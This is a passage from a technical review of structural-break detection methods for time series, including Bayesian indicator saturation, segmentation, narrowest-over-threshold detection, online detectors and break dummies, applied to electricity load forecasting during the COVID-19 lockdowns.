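A spike-and-slab prior can be used to estimate the probability of each break, unlike a Laplace prior, which gives no probability to a coefficient of exactly zero. It assumes that each candidate coefficient is either exactly zero (the spike) or comes from a wide distribution (the slab). A simulation algorithm then draws many combinations of breaks, more often drawing those that fit the data and the prior well. The share of draws that include a given break estimates its inclusion probability.

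Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma (2026), in *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression*, apply this to step dummies. Their slab has the density

$$p(b)=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{v}{\pi}}\;\frac{1}{b^2}\;e^{-v\sigma^2/b^2},$$

where $v$ sets the scale. This density falls to zero at $b = 0$, so a break that belongs in the model is unlikely to be tiny. With their default of $v = 1.92$, the prior probability that a break is smaller than σ is 5%.

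An ordinary slab, such as a normal distribution, is highest near zero, so the evidence against a false break grows only with the square root of the sample size. Because the number of candidate dates grows in proportion to the sample size, the expected number of false breaks still increases. With a slab that vanishes at zero, the evidence grows almost exponentially and can grow faster than the number of candidate dates.

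No choice of slab can identify the exact date of a moderate break, because the step dummies for neighbouring dates are almost identical. The inclusion probability may spread over several dates. For example, it might be 0.30 for 13 March, 0.35 for 14 March and 0.25 for 15 March, with no draw including more than one of these dates. No date then has a probability of 0.5 or more, although the probability of a break on one of the three days is 0.90.

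Konrad and colleagues therefore also compute the probability of at least one break within a window of dates. They report a single date if this probability exceeds 0.5, two consecutive dates if it exceeds 0.67, and three if it exceeds 0.83. These thresholds come from assigning the same loss to a false report and a missed break, and a third of that loss to each extra date in the window. With these losses, they would never report a window of four dates. Their proof that such windows find the correct number of breaks in large samples requires the maximum window length to grow with the sample, so it does not cover a fixed limit of three dates.

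Windows are most useful for gradual changes. In annual data on transport emissions from 15 European countries, the method confirmed most of the large falls that saturation had found. It also detected falls that saturation had missed in six countries, such as one in Denmark spread over 2010–14. The researchers link these falls to biofuel quotas, taxes and other policies, but several policies were in force in most years, so a plausible match is easy to find.

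### Results with few and many breaks

Konrad and colleagues compared their method against saturation and the adaptive lasso on simulated data for ten units (such as countries) over 30 periods. Each unit had 27 candidate break dates. In the sparse design, four units had one break each. In the dense design, four units had one break each and another four had two each, for a total of 12 breaks among 270 candidates. Saturation used a significance level of 1%.

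They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a method detects most true breaks and most of the breaks it selects are true. The table shows the Bayesian method's score divided by that of saturation, so a value above 1 means the Bayesian method scored higher.

| Design | Breaks of 2σ | Breaks of 3σ | Breaks of 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 30 periods | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sparse, 100 periods | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.45 |
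| Dense, 30 periods | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.54 |
| Dense, 100 periods | 2.22 | 2.90 | 2.93 |
| Dense, 30 periods, with a separate intercept for each unit | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

With few breaks and short series, the two methods performed about equally well. With many breaks, saturation missed more of them, possibly because breaks outside the current block inflate the estimated error variance. For example, suppose a shift of 4σ lasts for ten observations in a sample of 100. If the regression omits this shift, the estimated standard deviation nearly doubles in the half of the sample that contains it, and the test statistics that depend on that estimate are nearly halved.

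Part of the Bayesian method's advantage in longer series probably comes from the fixed significance level. With 100 periods there are 970 candidates, so a 1% rate implies almost ten false breaks, more than twice the number of true breaks in the sparse design. Following Nielsen and Qian's advice to lower the rate in larger samples might have narrowed the gap. The advantage nearly disappeared when the regression had a separate intercept for each unit, but was large again, at 42–85%, when the regression also had one for each period.

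The adaptive lasso did much worse than the other two methods in the sparse design. In one set of simulations, its false selection rate was so high that the researchers left it off the chart. They used ridge regression to set its weights but do not report how they chose λ, so a λ that was too small may explain the poor result. Neither these experiments nor those with LARS tested the plain lasso with the BIC, so they do not show how it compares with saturation or the Bayesian method.

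### Bayesian selection and hourly load

The Bayesian method would need several changes to handle the electricity model. Its algorithm treats each unit separately and, in the simulations, considered 27 candidates at a time. Each country's load series has up to 3,312 overlapping candidates, which the algorithm would have to consider together.

The default prior also gives every candidate a 50% chance of being a break. For the electricity model, this means a prior expectation of 1,656 breaks, the same implausible number as under the ordinary BIC. The researchers offer an alternative that makes every number of breaks equally likely, as the extended BIC does with $\gamma = 1$. This made little difference in their simulations, but those had far fewer candidates than the electricity model.

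The slab is the most serious obstacle, because it assumes that breaks smaller than one standard deviation of the error are rare. This is reasonable for a model without lags, but in an autoregression for hourly load an intercept shift of 0.2σ can matter a great deal. With $v = 1.92$, the prior probability of a break that small is about $10^{-22}$. If the shift lasted 30 days and its estimate were 5.3 standard errors from zero, the data would still favour no break by almost 30,000 to 1. With $v = 0.0048$, which gives a 5% probability to breaks below 0.05σ, the same data would favour a break by more than 100,000 to 1.

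## Dividing a series into segments and detecting breaks as data arrive

The methods described so far start with a large set of break dummies and discard most of them. An older approach searches directly for the dates that best divide the series into regimes. According to *Change-Point Detection in Time Series* (2024), econometricians mostly minimise either the sum of squared errors or that sum plus a lasso-type penalty. Bai and Perron's *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (2003) explains how to do this without the penalty. For each number of breaks, their method finds the dates that give the smallest total squared error. The analyst then uses tests or an information criterion to choose the number of breaks.

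### An example with eight days

Suppose that average daily load over eight consecutive days is 50, 52, 51, 49, 48, 44, 45 and 43 GW, and that the model contains only a level. Without a break, the level is 47.75 GW and the squared errors add up to 79.5. A single break can fall in seven places, and for each the method fits separate means to the days before and after the break. The middle column of the table gives the results.

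| Last day before the latest break | Squared error with one break | Squared error with two breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.7 | – |
| 2 | 51.3 | 49.3 |
| 3 | 28.8 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| 5 | **12.0** | **4.5** |
| 6 | 42.0 | 12.0 |
| 7 | 53.7 | 10.5 |

The best single break comes after day 5, when the mean falls from 50 to 44.

The search for two breaks reuses earlier results. If the later break comes after day $k$, the earlier one must be the best single break within the first $k$ days, whatever happens afterwards. Let $C(k,t)$ be the squared error of days $k+1$ to $t$ around their own mean, and $Q_m(t)$ the smallest squared error for the first $t$ days with $m$ breaks. Then

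$$Q_m(t)=\min_{k<t}\big[\,Q_{m-1}(k)+C(k,t)\,\big].$$

This recursion is an example of dynamic programming, which solves a large problem using stored solutions to smaller ones. For $k = 5$, the best single break within the first five days comes after day 3 and leaves an error of 2.5. The last three days add 2, for a total of 4.5.

Adding breaks never increases the squared error of the best fit, so the squared error alone can't determine how many to use. The modified BIC that penalises a break date three times as much as a coefficient gives scores of 18.4, 11.6 and 12.0 for zero, one and two breaks, so one break is best by a small margin on this criterion. The analyst must also limit the number of breaks or set a minimum regime length, because seven breaks would make every day its own regime, reducing the squared error to zero and the score to minus infinity.

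The lasso with standardised step dummies also selects the break after day 5 first, but it adds a second step after day 4 once the penalty is low enough for the estimated fall to exceed 1.4 GW. A penalty high enough to leave a single break therefore shrinks a fall of 6 GW by more than three-quarters. Segmentation can select a single break without shrinking the estimated fall, because it limits only the number of breaks.

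### Searching long series

There are about 78 trillion ways to place five breaks in the 1,567 days of the electricity sample. Dynamic programming needs only the squared error of each regime, and there are just 1.2 million regimes, each defined by a first and a last day. Casini and Perron say that trying every combination is impractical with more than two breaks, whereas dynamic programming takes only slightly longer for five breaks than for two.

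Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz describe a faster version for criteria that add the same penalty for every break. On each day, it computes the criterion's value for every possible date of the most recent break. It then permanently discards any date whose value exceeds the lowest by more than the penalty for one break, because adding a break today would give a lower value whatever the later data look like. If breaks keep occurring at a steady average rate, the running time can grow in proportion to the length of the series rather than its square.

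The guarantee of an exact minimum is weaker when some coefficients stay the same in all regimes, because the squared error of one regime then depends on coefficients that the other regimes help to estimate. The usual solution is to alternate between finding the break dates with the common coefficients held fixed and re-estimating those coefficients. Casini and Perron report that this rarely takes many rounds, but Estima, the maker of the econometrics program RATS, warns that its own faster procedure may miss the best set of dates. Narajewski and Ziel's model would have this problem because its lag coefficients are common to all regimes.

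### Testing for the number of breaks

Boldea and Hall describe the usual sequence of tests, which compares no breaks with one, then one with two, and so on up to a maximum of five. They suggest a 1% significance level for each test, which keeps the level of the whole sequence at or below 5%. They also recommend bootstrap critical values. The bootstrap simulates many series without breaks, using the fitted model and its residuals multiplied by random numbers, and records how large the test statistic becomes by chance.

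The sequence of tests can stop too early. If demand falls and later returns to its old level, a test that allows only one break may find nothing, because no single date separates a high period from a low one. Casini and Perron therefore recommend first testing for no breaks against any number up to a maximum. If that test finds breaks, the sequence can start from one break or more.

### Confidence intervals for break dates

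Unlike the lasso, segmentation comes with a theory of how precise the dates are. For a shift of size $\delta$ in the mean of a series with independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard 95% interval is approximately

$$\pm\left(11\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}+1\right)$$

observations. If daily load fluctuates with a standard deviation of 3, this gives ±2 days for a fall of 10 and ±12 days for a fall of 3. A longer history doesn't narrow the interval, since only the observations near the break help to date it.

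Nikseresht reports such intervals for daily load, allowing for autocorrelated errors. The interval is ±21 days for the PJM break of May 2019 and between ±11 and ±44 days for four breaks in New England. The narrowest is centred on 14 September 2008, the day before Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, but it spans more than three weeks and would include many other events that month.

Casini and Perron report that the standard versions of these intervals contain the true break date less often than they should when breaks are small. An alternative by Elliott and Müller contains it more reliably, but in models with lagged values it can cover the whole sample even when the break is large. The standard theory also assumes that breaks lie far apart, which is doubtful for the Italian restrictions of 12 and 23 March 2020. *Validating multiple structural change models*, a replication of Bai and Perron's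 examples, confirmed most of their findings but could not reproduce some of the intervals, apparently because of numerical problems in the original software.

Even so, the theory behind segmentation is more complete than the theory behind the lasso. It allows autocorrelated errors, while most of the lasso results that Casini and Perron reviewed in 2018 required independent errors.

### Separate dates for different hours

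Segmentation is poorly suited to profile shifts. In standard segmentation, every coefficient that may change gets a new value at every break. If the model lets the intercept for each of the 168 hours of the week change, a later start on Sundays requires 168 new coefficients, although one would be enough. The analyst can forbid some changes, but has to decide in advance which ones.

Another option is to divide the data into 168 weekly series, one for each hour of the week, and segment each separately. Nasiadka, Nitka and Weron (2022), in *Calibration window selection based on change-point detection for forecasting electricity prices*, similarly treat each of the 24 hours of the day as its own series of German electricity prices. For the load data, each weekly series would have about 224 values, only six or seven of them after 1 March 2020. The fact that load fell at most other hours in the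 same week would not help to detect a break at 7 am on Sunday.

The electricity model combines a level shift common to all hours with extra shifts at some of them. Dynamic programming can't easily handle this, because the best break dates for one hour depend on the dates for all the others. Even if each hour of the week had at most one break, and it came after 1 March, there would be about $10^{147}$ combinations of dates. The lasso avoids this search because each dummy has its own date and penalised coefficient.

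Casini and Perron describe methods for several equations whose breaks occur close together but not simultaneously. In principle, these methods could allow morning load to change a few days before evening load. But they require the analyst to know the order of the breaks, which someone studying changing load profiles might want to find out.

### Binary segmentation and narrower intervals

Binary segmentation finds breaks one at a time. It looks for the best single break in the whole series, divides the series there, and repeats the search in each part until no break is strong enough. For observations $s$ to $e$, it measures the evidence for a break after observation $b$ by

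$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}}\;\big|\bar y_1-\bar y_2\big|,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of observations before and after the break, and $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$ their means. The square of this statistic is the reduction in squared error, so in the example with eight days the first break again comes after day 5, with a value of 8.2. The best further break has a value of only 2.7, and a threshold of 3 would exclude it.

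The method is fast, but a fall and a recovery can cancel out. Suppose load is 10 lower for 30 days in the middle of a 1,000-day series, with independent errors of standard deviation 3. The best single break has an expected statistic of 9.2, or 3.1 standard errors, which is not much for a search over 999 dates. A 60-day interval containing 30 normal days and then the 30 low ones gives 38.7, or 12.9 standard errors. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show a case with 200 observations and breaks at 80, 100 and 120, where the statistic for the whole series peaks near 30. When they restrict the search to observations 66 to 135, the middle break is clear.

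Baranowski, Chen and Fryzlewicz (2016), in *Narrowest-Over-Threshold Change-point Detection*, build on this idea. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw many intervals of the series at random.
2. In each interval, find the best single break and its statistic.
3. Among the intervals whose statistic exceeds a threshold, choose the shortest and record its break.
4. Repeat the procedure to the left and right of that break, until no interval exceeds the threshold.

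A short interval is unlikely to contain two breaks, so the method's assumption of a single break usually holds there. An earlier method, wild binary segmentation, also draws random intervals but chooses the one with the largest statistic, which may contain several breaks. This matters less for shifts in level, because in data without noise the best single break always coincides with a true one. For changes in slope, the best single break can be far from any true one. Baranowski and colleagues give the example of a line that rises until observation 350, stays flat until 650 and then falls. The best fit with one change of slope places the change at 500, midway between the two true ones.

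The method can also look for changes in variance, and Nasiadka and colleagues use it this way for volatile electricity prices. They search a two-year window for up to 12 breaks at each hour of the day, and move the window forward one day at a time. Many of the breaks stayed on the same or neighbouring dates as the window moved. This suggests the dates don't depend much on where the window starts and ends, though it doesn't show that they are correct.

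### Deciding without later data

All these methods work retrospectively on a complete sample. Online detection means deciding each day whether a break has already happened, and waiting for more data makes the decision more reliable but less useful. Nikseresht's detector monitors each day's average forecast error. It predicts that error from those of the previous 60 days and uses only the unpredicted part, $a_D$, called the innovation.

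In the simplest case, the errors are independent and the size of the possible shift, $\delta$, is known. Each day after the supposed start of the shift then adds

$$\frac{\delta}{\varsigma^2}\left(a_D-\frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

to the evidence, where $\varsigma$ is the standard deviation of the innovations. The running total is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the recent errors are with the shift than without it. If there is a shift, the total rises by $\delta^2/(2\varsigma^2)$ a day on average; if there is none, it falls by the same amount. The detector keeps such a total for every possible starting day in the last 60 days except the latest two. Because the size of the shift is unknown, it averages the likelihood ratio over a normal distribution of sizes with a standard deviation of 2% of average load.

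The detector raises an alarm when the largest likelihood ratio reaches a threshold $A$, which Nikseresht sets at 1,826, the number of days in five years. If nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio for each starting day has an expected value of at most 1. The sum of the ratios over all past starting days therefore grows by at most 1 a day on average, and takes at least $A$ days on average to reach $A$. The largest ratio can't reach $A$ before the sum does, so the average time to a false alarm is at least five years.

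This guarantee requires normal errors with known autocorrelations, but in practice the detector has to use estimates of them. When the assumptions hold, the guarantee is very conservative. In simulations with a threshold of 200, the average time to a false alarm was at least 1,813 days. A detector that did not account for long memory raised a false alarm after 75 days on average when the memory parameter $d$ was 0.3.

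### Why persistent errors delay the alarm

Runs of persistent errors resemble a shift in level. The prediction from past errors also adapts to a real shift, which hides part of it. With $d = 0.3$, a shift changes the innovation by its full size on the first day, 70% of it on the second, 54% on the fourth and about 28% after a month. The evidence gained each day depends on the square of this share, so after a month it is only about 8% of what it was on the first day.

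The next table gives Nikseresht's approximate delays for a threshold of 1,826.

| Memory parameter $d$ | Shift of one standard deviation | Shift of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 days | 4 days |
| 0.2 | 67 days | 8 days |
| 0.3 | 350 days | 14 days |

In simulations of the smaller shift, average delays were 5–55% longer than the formula predicts. Because the detector checks only for shifts that began in the last 60 days, it may miss small shifts in persistent data. A missed shift does limited harm to the daily forecasts because they also adapt to it. In theory, the extra squared error that builds up before the alarm is about 15 times the innovation variance, however persistent the data and however large the shift.

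### The alarms of 2020

Nikseresht ran the detector on PJM data from 2019 to 2021, and it raised five alarms.

| Alarm | Estimated start | Estimated shift | Event nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2019 | 14 March 2019 | −3.13 GW | – |
| 5 April 2020 | 9 March 2020 | −3.89 GW | COVID-19 restrictions |
| 22 June 2020 | 2 June 2020 | +4.42 GW | Reopening |
| 17 July 2021 | 8 July 2021 | −5.03 GW | – |
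| 22 July 2021 | 18 July 2021 | +6.56 GW | – |

The fall of 3.89 GW is about 4% of PJM's average load. The alarm came 27 days after the estimated start, when it was already obvious that something had changed. The estimated start date of 9 March is uncertain, and Nikseresht gives no interval for it. The first statewide stay-at-home order in the United States, in California, came on 19 March, so the estimate may be too early, or the detector may have picked up something else first.

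Three of the five alarms have no known cause. At a rate of one false alarm every five years, three years of data should produce about 0.6 false alarms. The unexplained alarms may reflect real changes that Nikseresht could not identify, or the PJM errors may not fit the model's assumptions. The record in New England is better, where eight of 11 alarms in nine years came within days of a major storm or the recovery from it.

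The storm alarms show again how hard it is to tell a break from an outlier at the end of a series. The detector treated the ice storm of December 2008 as a level shift of −1.05 GW from 12 December, and a week later raised a second alarm for a rise of 0.66 GW from 15 December.

The same happened more slowly in 2020. After the April alarm, the detector lowered the forecast level from 9 March onwards with no end date, as a permanent break dummy would. By June the fall had reversed, and the second correction left the level 0.53 GW above its pre-pandemic value. The April correction stayed in place for the 20 days between the estimated recovery and the second alarm.

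Nikseresht's detector would also miss a change in the daily profile that left the day's average the same. A separate detector for each hour of the week could find such changes, but it would get only one new observation a week. If a shift still had to cover at least three observations, the detector could not detect a later start on Sundays until the third Sunday.

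## Whether modelling breaks makes forecasts more accurate

A break dummy stops old data from pulling a forecast towards a level that no longer holds. But the forecast then depends on an estimate from the few observations since the break. Narajewski and Ziel did not measure whether break dummies made their model more accurate, so the evidence comes from simple arithmetic and from forecasting studies that handle breaks in other ways.

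### What a dummy gains and what it costs

Suppose that daily load fluctuates independently around a fixed level with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the level shifts by $\delta$ after $n$ days. After another $m$ days, a forecaster who ignores the break predicts the average of all $n+m$ days, while one who adds a dummy predicts the average of the last $m$. Apart from the next day's own fluctuation, which nobody can predict, the expected squared errors are

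$$\Big(\frac{n}{n+m}\Big)^2\delta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n+m}\ \text{ without the dummy,}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\ \text{ with it.}$$

The first expression is almost all bias and the second is all estimation error. The dummy gives the smaller error when

$$|\delta|>\sigma\sqrt{\frac1m+\frac1n},$$

which is the rule from the earlier example with daily load: the true shift has to exceed one standard error of its estimate. The table uses $\sigma = 3$ and $n = 1{,}000$.

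| Days since the break | With the dummy | Ignoring a fall of 1 | Ignoring a fall of 2 | Ignoring a fall of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 99.8 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 99.2 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 98.2 |
| 36 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 93.2 |

The next day's fluctuation adds 9 to every mean squared error. With that included, the dummy cuts the root mean squared error from 10.4 to 3.4 four days after a fall of 10, but raises it from 3.6 to 4.2 one day after a fall of 2.

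These figures assume the forecaster knows the date of the break. Ten days after a fall of 10, a correctly dated dummy has an expected squared error of 0.9. If the dummy starts two days too late, the forecaster loses two observations and the error rises only to 1.1. If it starts two days too early, the average includes two days at the old level and the error rises to 3.5.

The forecaster doesn't know the size of the shift either, and has to use the estimate to decide whether to keep the dummy. The next table shows the expected squared error, in units of the squared standard error of the estimated shift, when the break date is known and the history is long. In the last column, the forecaster keeps the dummy only if its estimate exceeds 3.25 standard errors, which is the BIC's threshold in the hourly electricity sample.

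| True shift, in standard errors | No dummy | Always a dummy | Dummy only if it passes the BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 36 | 1 | 1.1 |

The BIC does well when there is no break or a very large one. It does worst for breaks near its threshold, which it misses about half the time. For a single suspected break, a forecaster would do better with a lower threshold than the BIC's, unless breaks are rare.

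With thousands of candidate breaks, a low threshold lets in too many false ones. A false dummy that passes the BIC has an estimate at least 3.25 standard errors from zero. If it applies to one hour of the week and is estimated from four observations, refitting by least squares adds at least 2.6$\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error at that hour, more than tripling it. A false level shift estimated from 720 hours can raise the expected squared error by as little as 1.5%.

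The lasso reduces this damage by shrinking every estimate, but it also shrinks the real shifts. With a penalty of 3.25 standard errors and $\sigma = 3$, it would correct only about half of a fall of 10 four days after the break, and more than four-fifths after 36 days. This is a reason to refit the large breaks without the penalty in a forecasting model, even if the smaller ones stay shrunk.

### Lagged load and the forecast horizon

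Past values of load already contain much of the information that a dummy would add. In the earlier example with coefficients of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.72 on load 1, 24 and 25 hours before, an intercept shift of only −0.002 eventually lowers load by about 10%. Once load has settled at the new level, the forecast from the model without a dummy is 0.2% too high for the next hour, about 2% too high a day ahead, 5% three days ahead and 8% a week ahead.

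A break dummy should therefore matter much more for a forecast one month ahead than for one a day ahead. But the break is also more likely to reverse over a longer horizon, and a permanent dummy assumes that it will last.

### Day-ahead forecasts in New England and PJM

Nikseresht measured the effect of breaks by removing one component at a time from a day-ahead load model. Each break in this model changes the level and the response to temperature. The model trains on the current regime, extended backwards if necessary to cover at least 365 days, so the breaks also determine how much history it uses. A separate component corrects the forecasts using the errors of the previous two weeks. The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of load, for four test years in New England and for 2019–2021 in PJM.

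| Version of the model | New England | PJM |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.53% | 2.13% |
| No breaks | 1.58% | 2.17% |
| Breaks from a BIC that ignores long memory | 1.65% | 2.33% |
| No online detector | 1.53% | 2.12% |
| No correction from recent errors | 2.36% | 3.50% |

In this model, ignoring breaks raised the forecast error by 3.1% of its value in New England and 1.7% in PJM. Selecting breaks with the version of the BIC that tends to find spurious ones when errors have long memory was worse than ignoring them, raising the error by 7.8% and 9.1%, respectively.

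Nikseresht explains that spurious regimes shorten the training window, which leaves less data for estimating all the model's other coefficients. Narajewski and Ziel's dummies don't shorten the window, so the ablation probably overstates how much false breaks would harm their forecasts.

The online detector made almost no difference to accuracy. By the time it raised an alarm, the correction from recent errors had already moved the forecasts towards the new level. The detector improved the score of the 90% prediction intervals in PJM very slightly, from 11.75 to 11.70 (lower is better).

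The comparison models also show that recent loads can reduce forecast errors. Without recent loads as inputs, boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, had an error of 1.80% in New England in 2008 and 3.56% in 2009, after the financial crisis had reduced demand. With recent loads, the error rose only from 1.55% to 2.14%. In PJM, the errors from 2019 to 2020 rose from 2.51% to 3.85% without recent loads, and from 2.34% to 2.66% with them. None of these boosted-tree models had a break term.

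### Year-ahead forecasts with the lockdown dates known

The best long-horizon test of a dummy comes from *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*. Its main model updates a slowly changing level each week by exponential smoothing and holds it constant over the forecast year. In France and Germany, the level closes about a third of any new gap between itself and demand each week, so after a month of lockdown it had moved roughly four-fifths of the way to the lower level of demand. Forecasts made in the spring of 2020 extended that low level over the next 52 weeks, although demand recovered much sooner.

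To correct this, the researchers added the temporary lockdown dummy described earlier. They call this version an "oracle" because it uses the actual lockdown dates, including any that fell after the forecast was made. The estimated effect was a fall of 5.6 GW in France and 3.3 GW in Germany. The table gives the average absolute error over 100 year-ahead forecasts, each based on four years of data.

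| Model | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Changing level, no lockdown dummy | 3.76 GW | 2.32 GW |
| Changing level, with lockdown dummy | 3.60 GW | 2.29 GW |
| No changing level | 3.53 GW | 2.40 GW |

The dummy reduced the error by about 4% in France and 1% in Germany. These are averages over several years of forecasts, and the first lockdowns hardly affected most of them, so the gain was larger for forecasts made in the spring of 2020. But a forecaster at the time could not have achieved the full gain, because nobody knew how long the restrictions would last.

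In France, the model with no changing level was still more accurate than the one with the dummy. Omitting the changing level also lowered the total error across the study's 24 countries from 16.8 to 16.1 GW, although it made the forecasts for Germany less accurate. The researchers nevertheless advise against omitting it in general, because the economy also causes lasting changes in load.

Narajewski and Ziel's dummies never switch off, so using them to forecast a year ahead would have led to the same mistake. A dummy that ends on an assumed reopening date would be safer, and the forecaster could compare several such dates.

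### One level shift at different distances

In the artificial monthly series in *SynForecast*, the effect of a level shift of three standard deviations on forecast error depends on when the shift occurs. The table gives each method's average error without a shift, relative to the in-sample error of a simple seasonal forecast, and the change that the shift causes.

| Start of the shift | Seasonal naive | Exponential smoothing | Neural network |
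|---|---|---|---|
| No shift: average error | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 72 months before the forecast | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 36 months before | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |
| 6 months before | +1.14 | +0.15 | +1.39 |
| 1 month before | +1.62 | +1.44 | +1.90 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | +1.14 | +1.28 | +1.33 |

(The neural network's figure for 18 months is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.23.)

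The network was the most accurate method when there was no shift, but exponential smoothing was far more accurate when a shift had occurred six months earlier. None of the three methods had a break dummy, so the increases in error give a rough estimate of how much a perfect correction could reduce it.

The largest possible gains come one month after the shift, when a dummy would be estimated from a single observation, which could also be an outlier. In the simple model with a fixed level, suppose the deviation is either a lasting shift of $3\sigma$ or a one-off disturbance of the same size. If it lasts, the expected squared forecast error rises by $\sigma^2$ with a dummy and by $9\sigma^2$ without one. If it doesn't, the error rises by $10\sigma^2$ with a dummy and is unchanged without one. The dummy is the better choice only if the probability of a lasting shift is above 56%. After one observation,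 that probability has to come from outside the series, for example from news of a lockdown.

No break term can prevent the losses in the last row, because the shift happens after the forecast.

### Choosing a shorter estimation window

A forecaster can also respond to a break by estimating the model on recent data only. In the model with one shift in level, a window of the last $R$ days that reaches back beyond the break has an expected squared error of

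$$\Big(1-\frac{m}{R}\Big)^2\delta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{R}.$$

The best window is sometimes longer than the period since the break. Nine days after a fall of 1, with $\sigma = 3$, a nine-day window has an error of 1.0 and an 18-day window has an error of 0.75. Half of the observations in the longer window are from before the fall, but the extra data reduce the estimation error by more than the bias they add. After a fall of 10, the best window contains only the nine days since the fall, and it gives the same forecast as a correctly dated dummy.

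Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, analyses this choice for regressions that first condense many series into a few common factors. When the coefficients change smoothly, the squared error due to estimation is at most of order

$$\frac1R+\frac1N+\frac{R^2}{T^2},$$

where $T$ is the length of the sample and $N$ the number of series behind the factors. The first term is estimation error, the second comes from estimating the factors, and the third is the bias from older data. Balancing the first and third terms gives a window proportional to $T^{2/3}$, so eight times as much history justifies a window four times as long.

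The method chooses the window whose forecast is closest to that of a more flexible model, in which the coefficients can change linearly over time. The next table compares the method's root mean squared error with that of a model fitted to the full sample, in simulations with 200 periods and 100 series.

| Simulated change | Error relative to the full sample |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One break halfway | 0.45 |
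| Gradual change | 0.55 |

These are large gains, but the conditions favoured a shorter window. The break moved the intercept by four times the standard deviation of the forecast equation's error and tripled the coefficient on the factor. Half the sample came after the break. The comparison also includes no model with a break dummy.

The electricity data are much less suitable, because the 46 days from 1 March 2020 are too few to identify an annual cycle. The simulations also impose a minimum window, which would be about 360 days for a daily series of this length, and most of those days would still predate the lockdowns.

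A model estimated on a short window of recent data should forecast better than one with a dummy when many coefficients change together and enough data have accumulated since the break to estimate them all. This is clearest when slope coefficients change, because an intercept dummy can't correct them. When mainly the level changes, a dummy has the advantage because data from before the break can still help estimate the other coefficients.

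### Averaging over several windows

Forecasts from short and long windows have different weaknesses, so their average can be more accurate than either. Nine days after a fall of 1, the nine-day average and the full-sample average both have an expected squared error of about 1.0. The mean of the two forecasts has an error of 0.5, because averaging halves the bias of the full-sample forecast and the random error of the nine-day forecast. Averaging works poorly after a large break. After a fall of 10, the equal-weighted mean has an error of 25, compared with 1.0 for the nine-day forecast.

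Zaborowski and Weron, in *Forecasting electricity prices in the day-ahead market*, compare averaging with break detection in four European markets, using 2023 to 2025 as the test period. They fit the same price regression to windows of 28 to 728 days. Some methods take a simple average of the forecasts from selected windows, or weight the forecasts using the lasso or the elastic net (a lasso with an extra penalty on squared coefficients). Others choose the window with PELT, a fast segmentation algorithm, allowing up to five breaks.

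Averaging forecasts gave the greatest accuracy and the best results in a simulation of trading with energy storage. Measured by average absolute error, the two best methods combined forecasts using lasso, with average ranks of 2.6 and 3.5 across the markets. A simple average of the forecasts from the 56-day and 728-day windows came third, and no method based on break detection reached the top five. One break-detection method came second on root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, but it also appears to average several forecasts, each with breaks found in a different variable. The forecast from the 728-day window alone came third on that measure.

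The comparison is more relevant to choosing a window than to adding dummies. The study uses break detection only to decide how much history to discard, and its regression contains no annual pattern that a short window would fail to estimate. Prices in these markets may also change too often for any one date to matter much. Averaging should do better than a dummy in that case, or when the break is small and its date uncertain. But after one large, well-dated fall, averaging still gives weight to forecasts the forecaster already knows are wrong.

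### Coefficients that update every day

A Kalman filter updates a model's coefficients after each new observation, so the model can follow a change without discarding its history. Obst and colleagues apply one to their additive model of French load. They keep the shape of each estimated effect, such as the curve for temperature, and multiply it by a coefficient that can change:

$$y_t=\theta_t'f(x_t)+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta_t.$$

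Here $f(x_t)$ contains a constant and the model's effects, and $\theta_t$ contains their ten coefficients. The variance of $\eta_t$ determines how quickly the coefficients can change. If the variance is zero, the coefficients are constant, and the filter estimates them more precisely over time. In two versions, the researchers specify a break by greatly increasing this variance once, at the start of the lockdown.

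The version with constant coefficients and one such increase is in effect an explicit break model, because it lets all ten coefficients change on a known date and penalises the square of each change. The table gives average percentage errors for this model and several alternatives.

| Model | 16 March–15 April 2020 | 16 April–7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Constant coefficients | 4.81% | 2.85% |
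| Drifting coefficients | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Constant coefficients with one break | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Drifting coefficients with one break | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Original model adjusted with Italian data | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Original model treating every day as a Saturday | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Combination without the Saturday model | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Combination with the Saturday model | 2.54% | 1.49% |

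Specifying the break cut the first month's error by 42% when the coefficients were otherwise constant, and by 25% when they could drift. This is the strongest evidence here that an explicit break term can improve short-term forecasts. The gain is much larger than in Nikseresht's ablation, probably because the French test covers only the weeks after an exceptionally large break, and because Nikseresht's model corrects its forecasts using two weeks of recent errors, while the French model has no comparable correction.

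Once the model had a break, letting its coefficients drift as well made almost no difference to accuracy, even in the second period, when France was reopening. Drift helped mainly when the model had no break date. It did no harm before the lockdown, when the error was 1.26% with drifting coefficients and 1.38% with constant ones.

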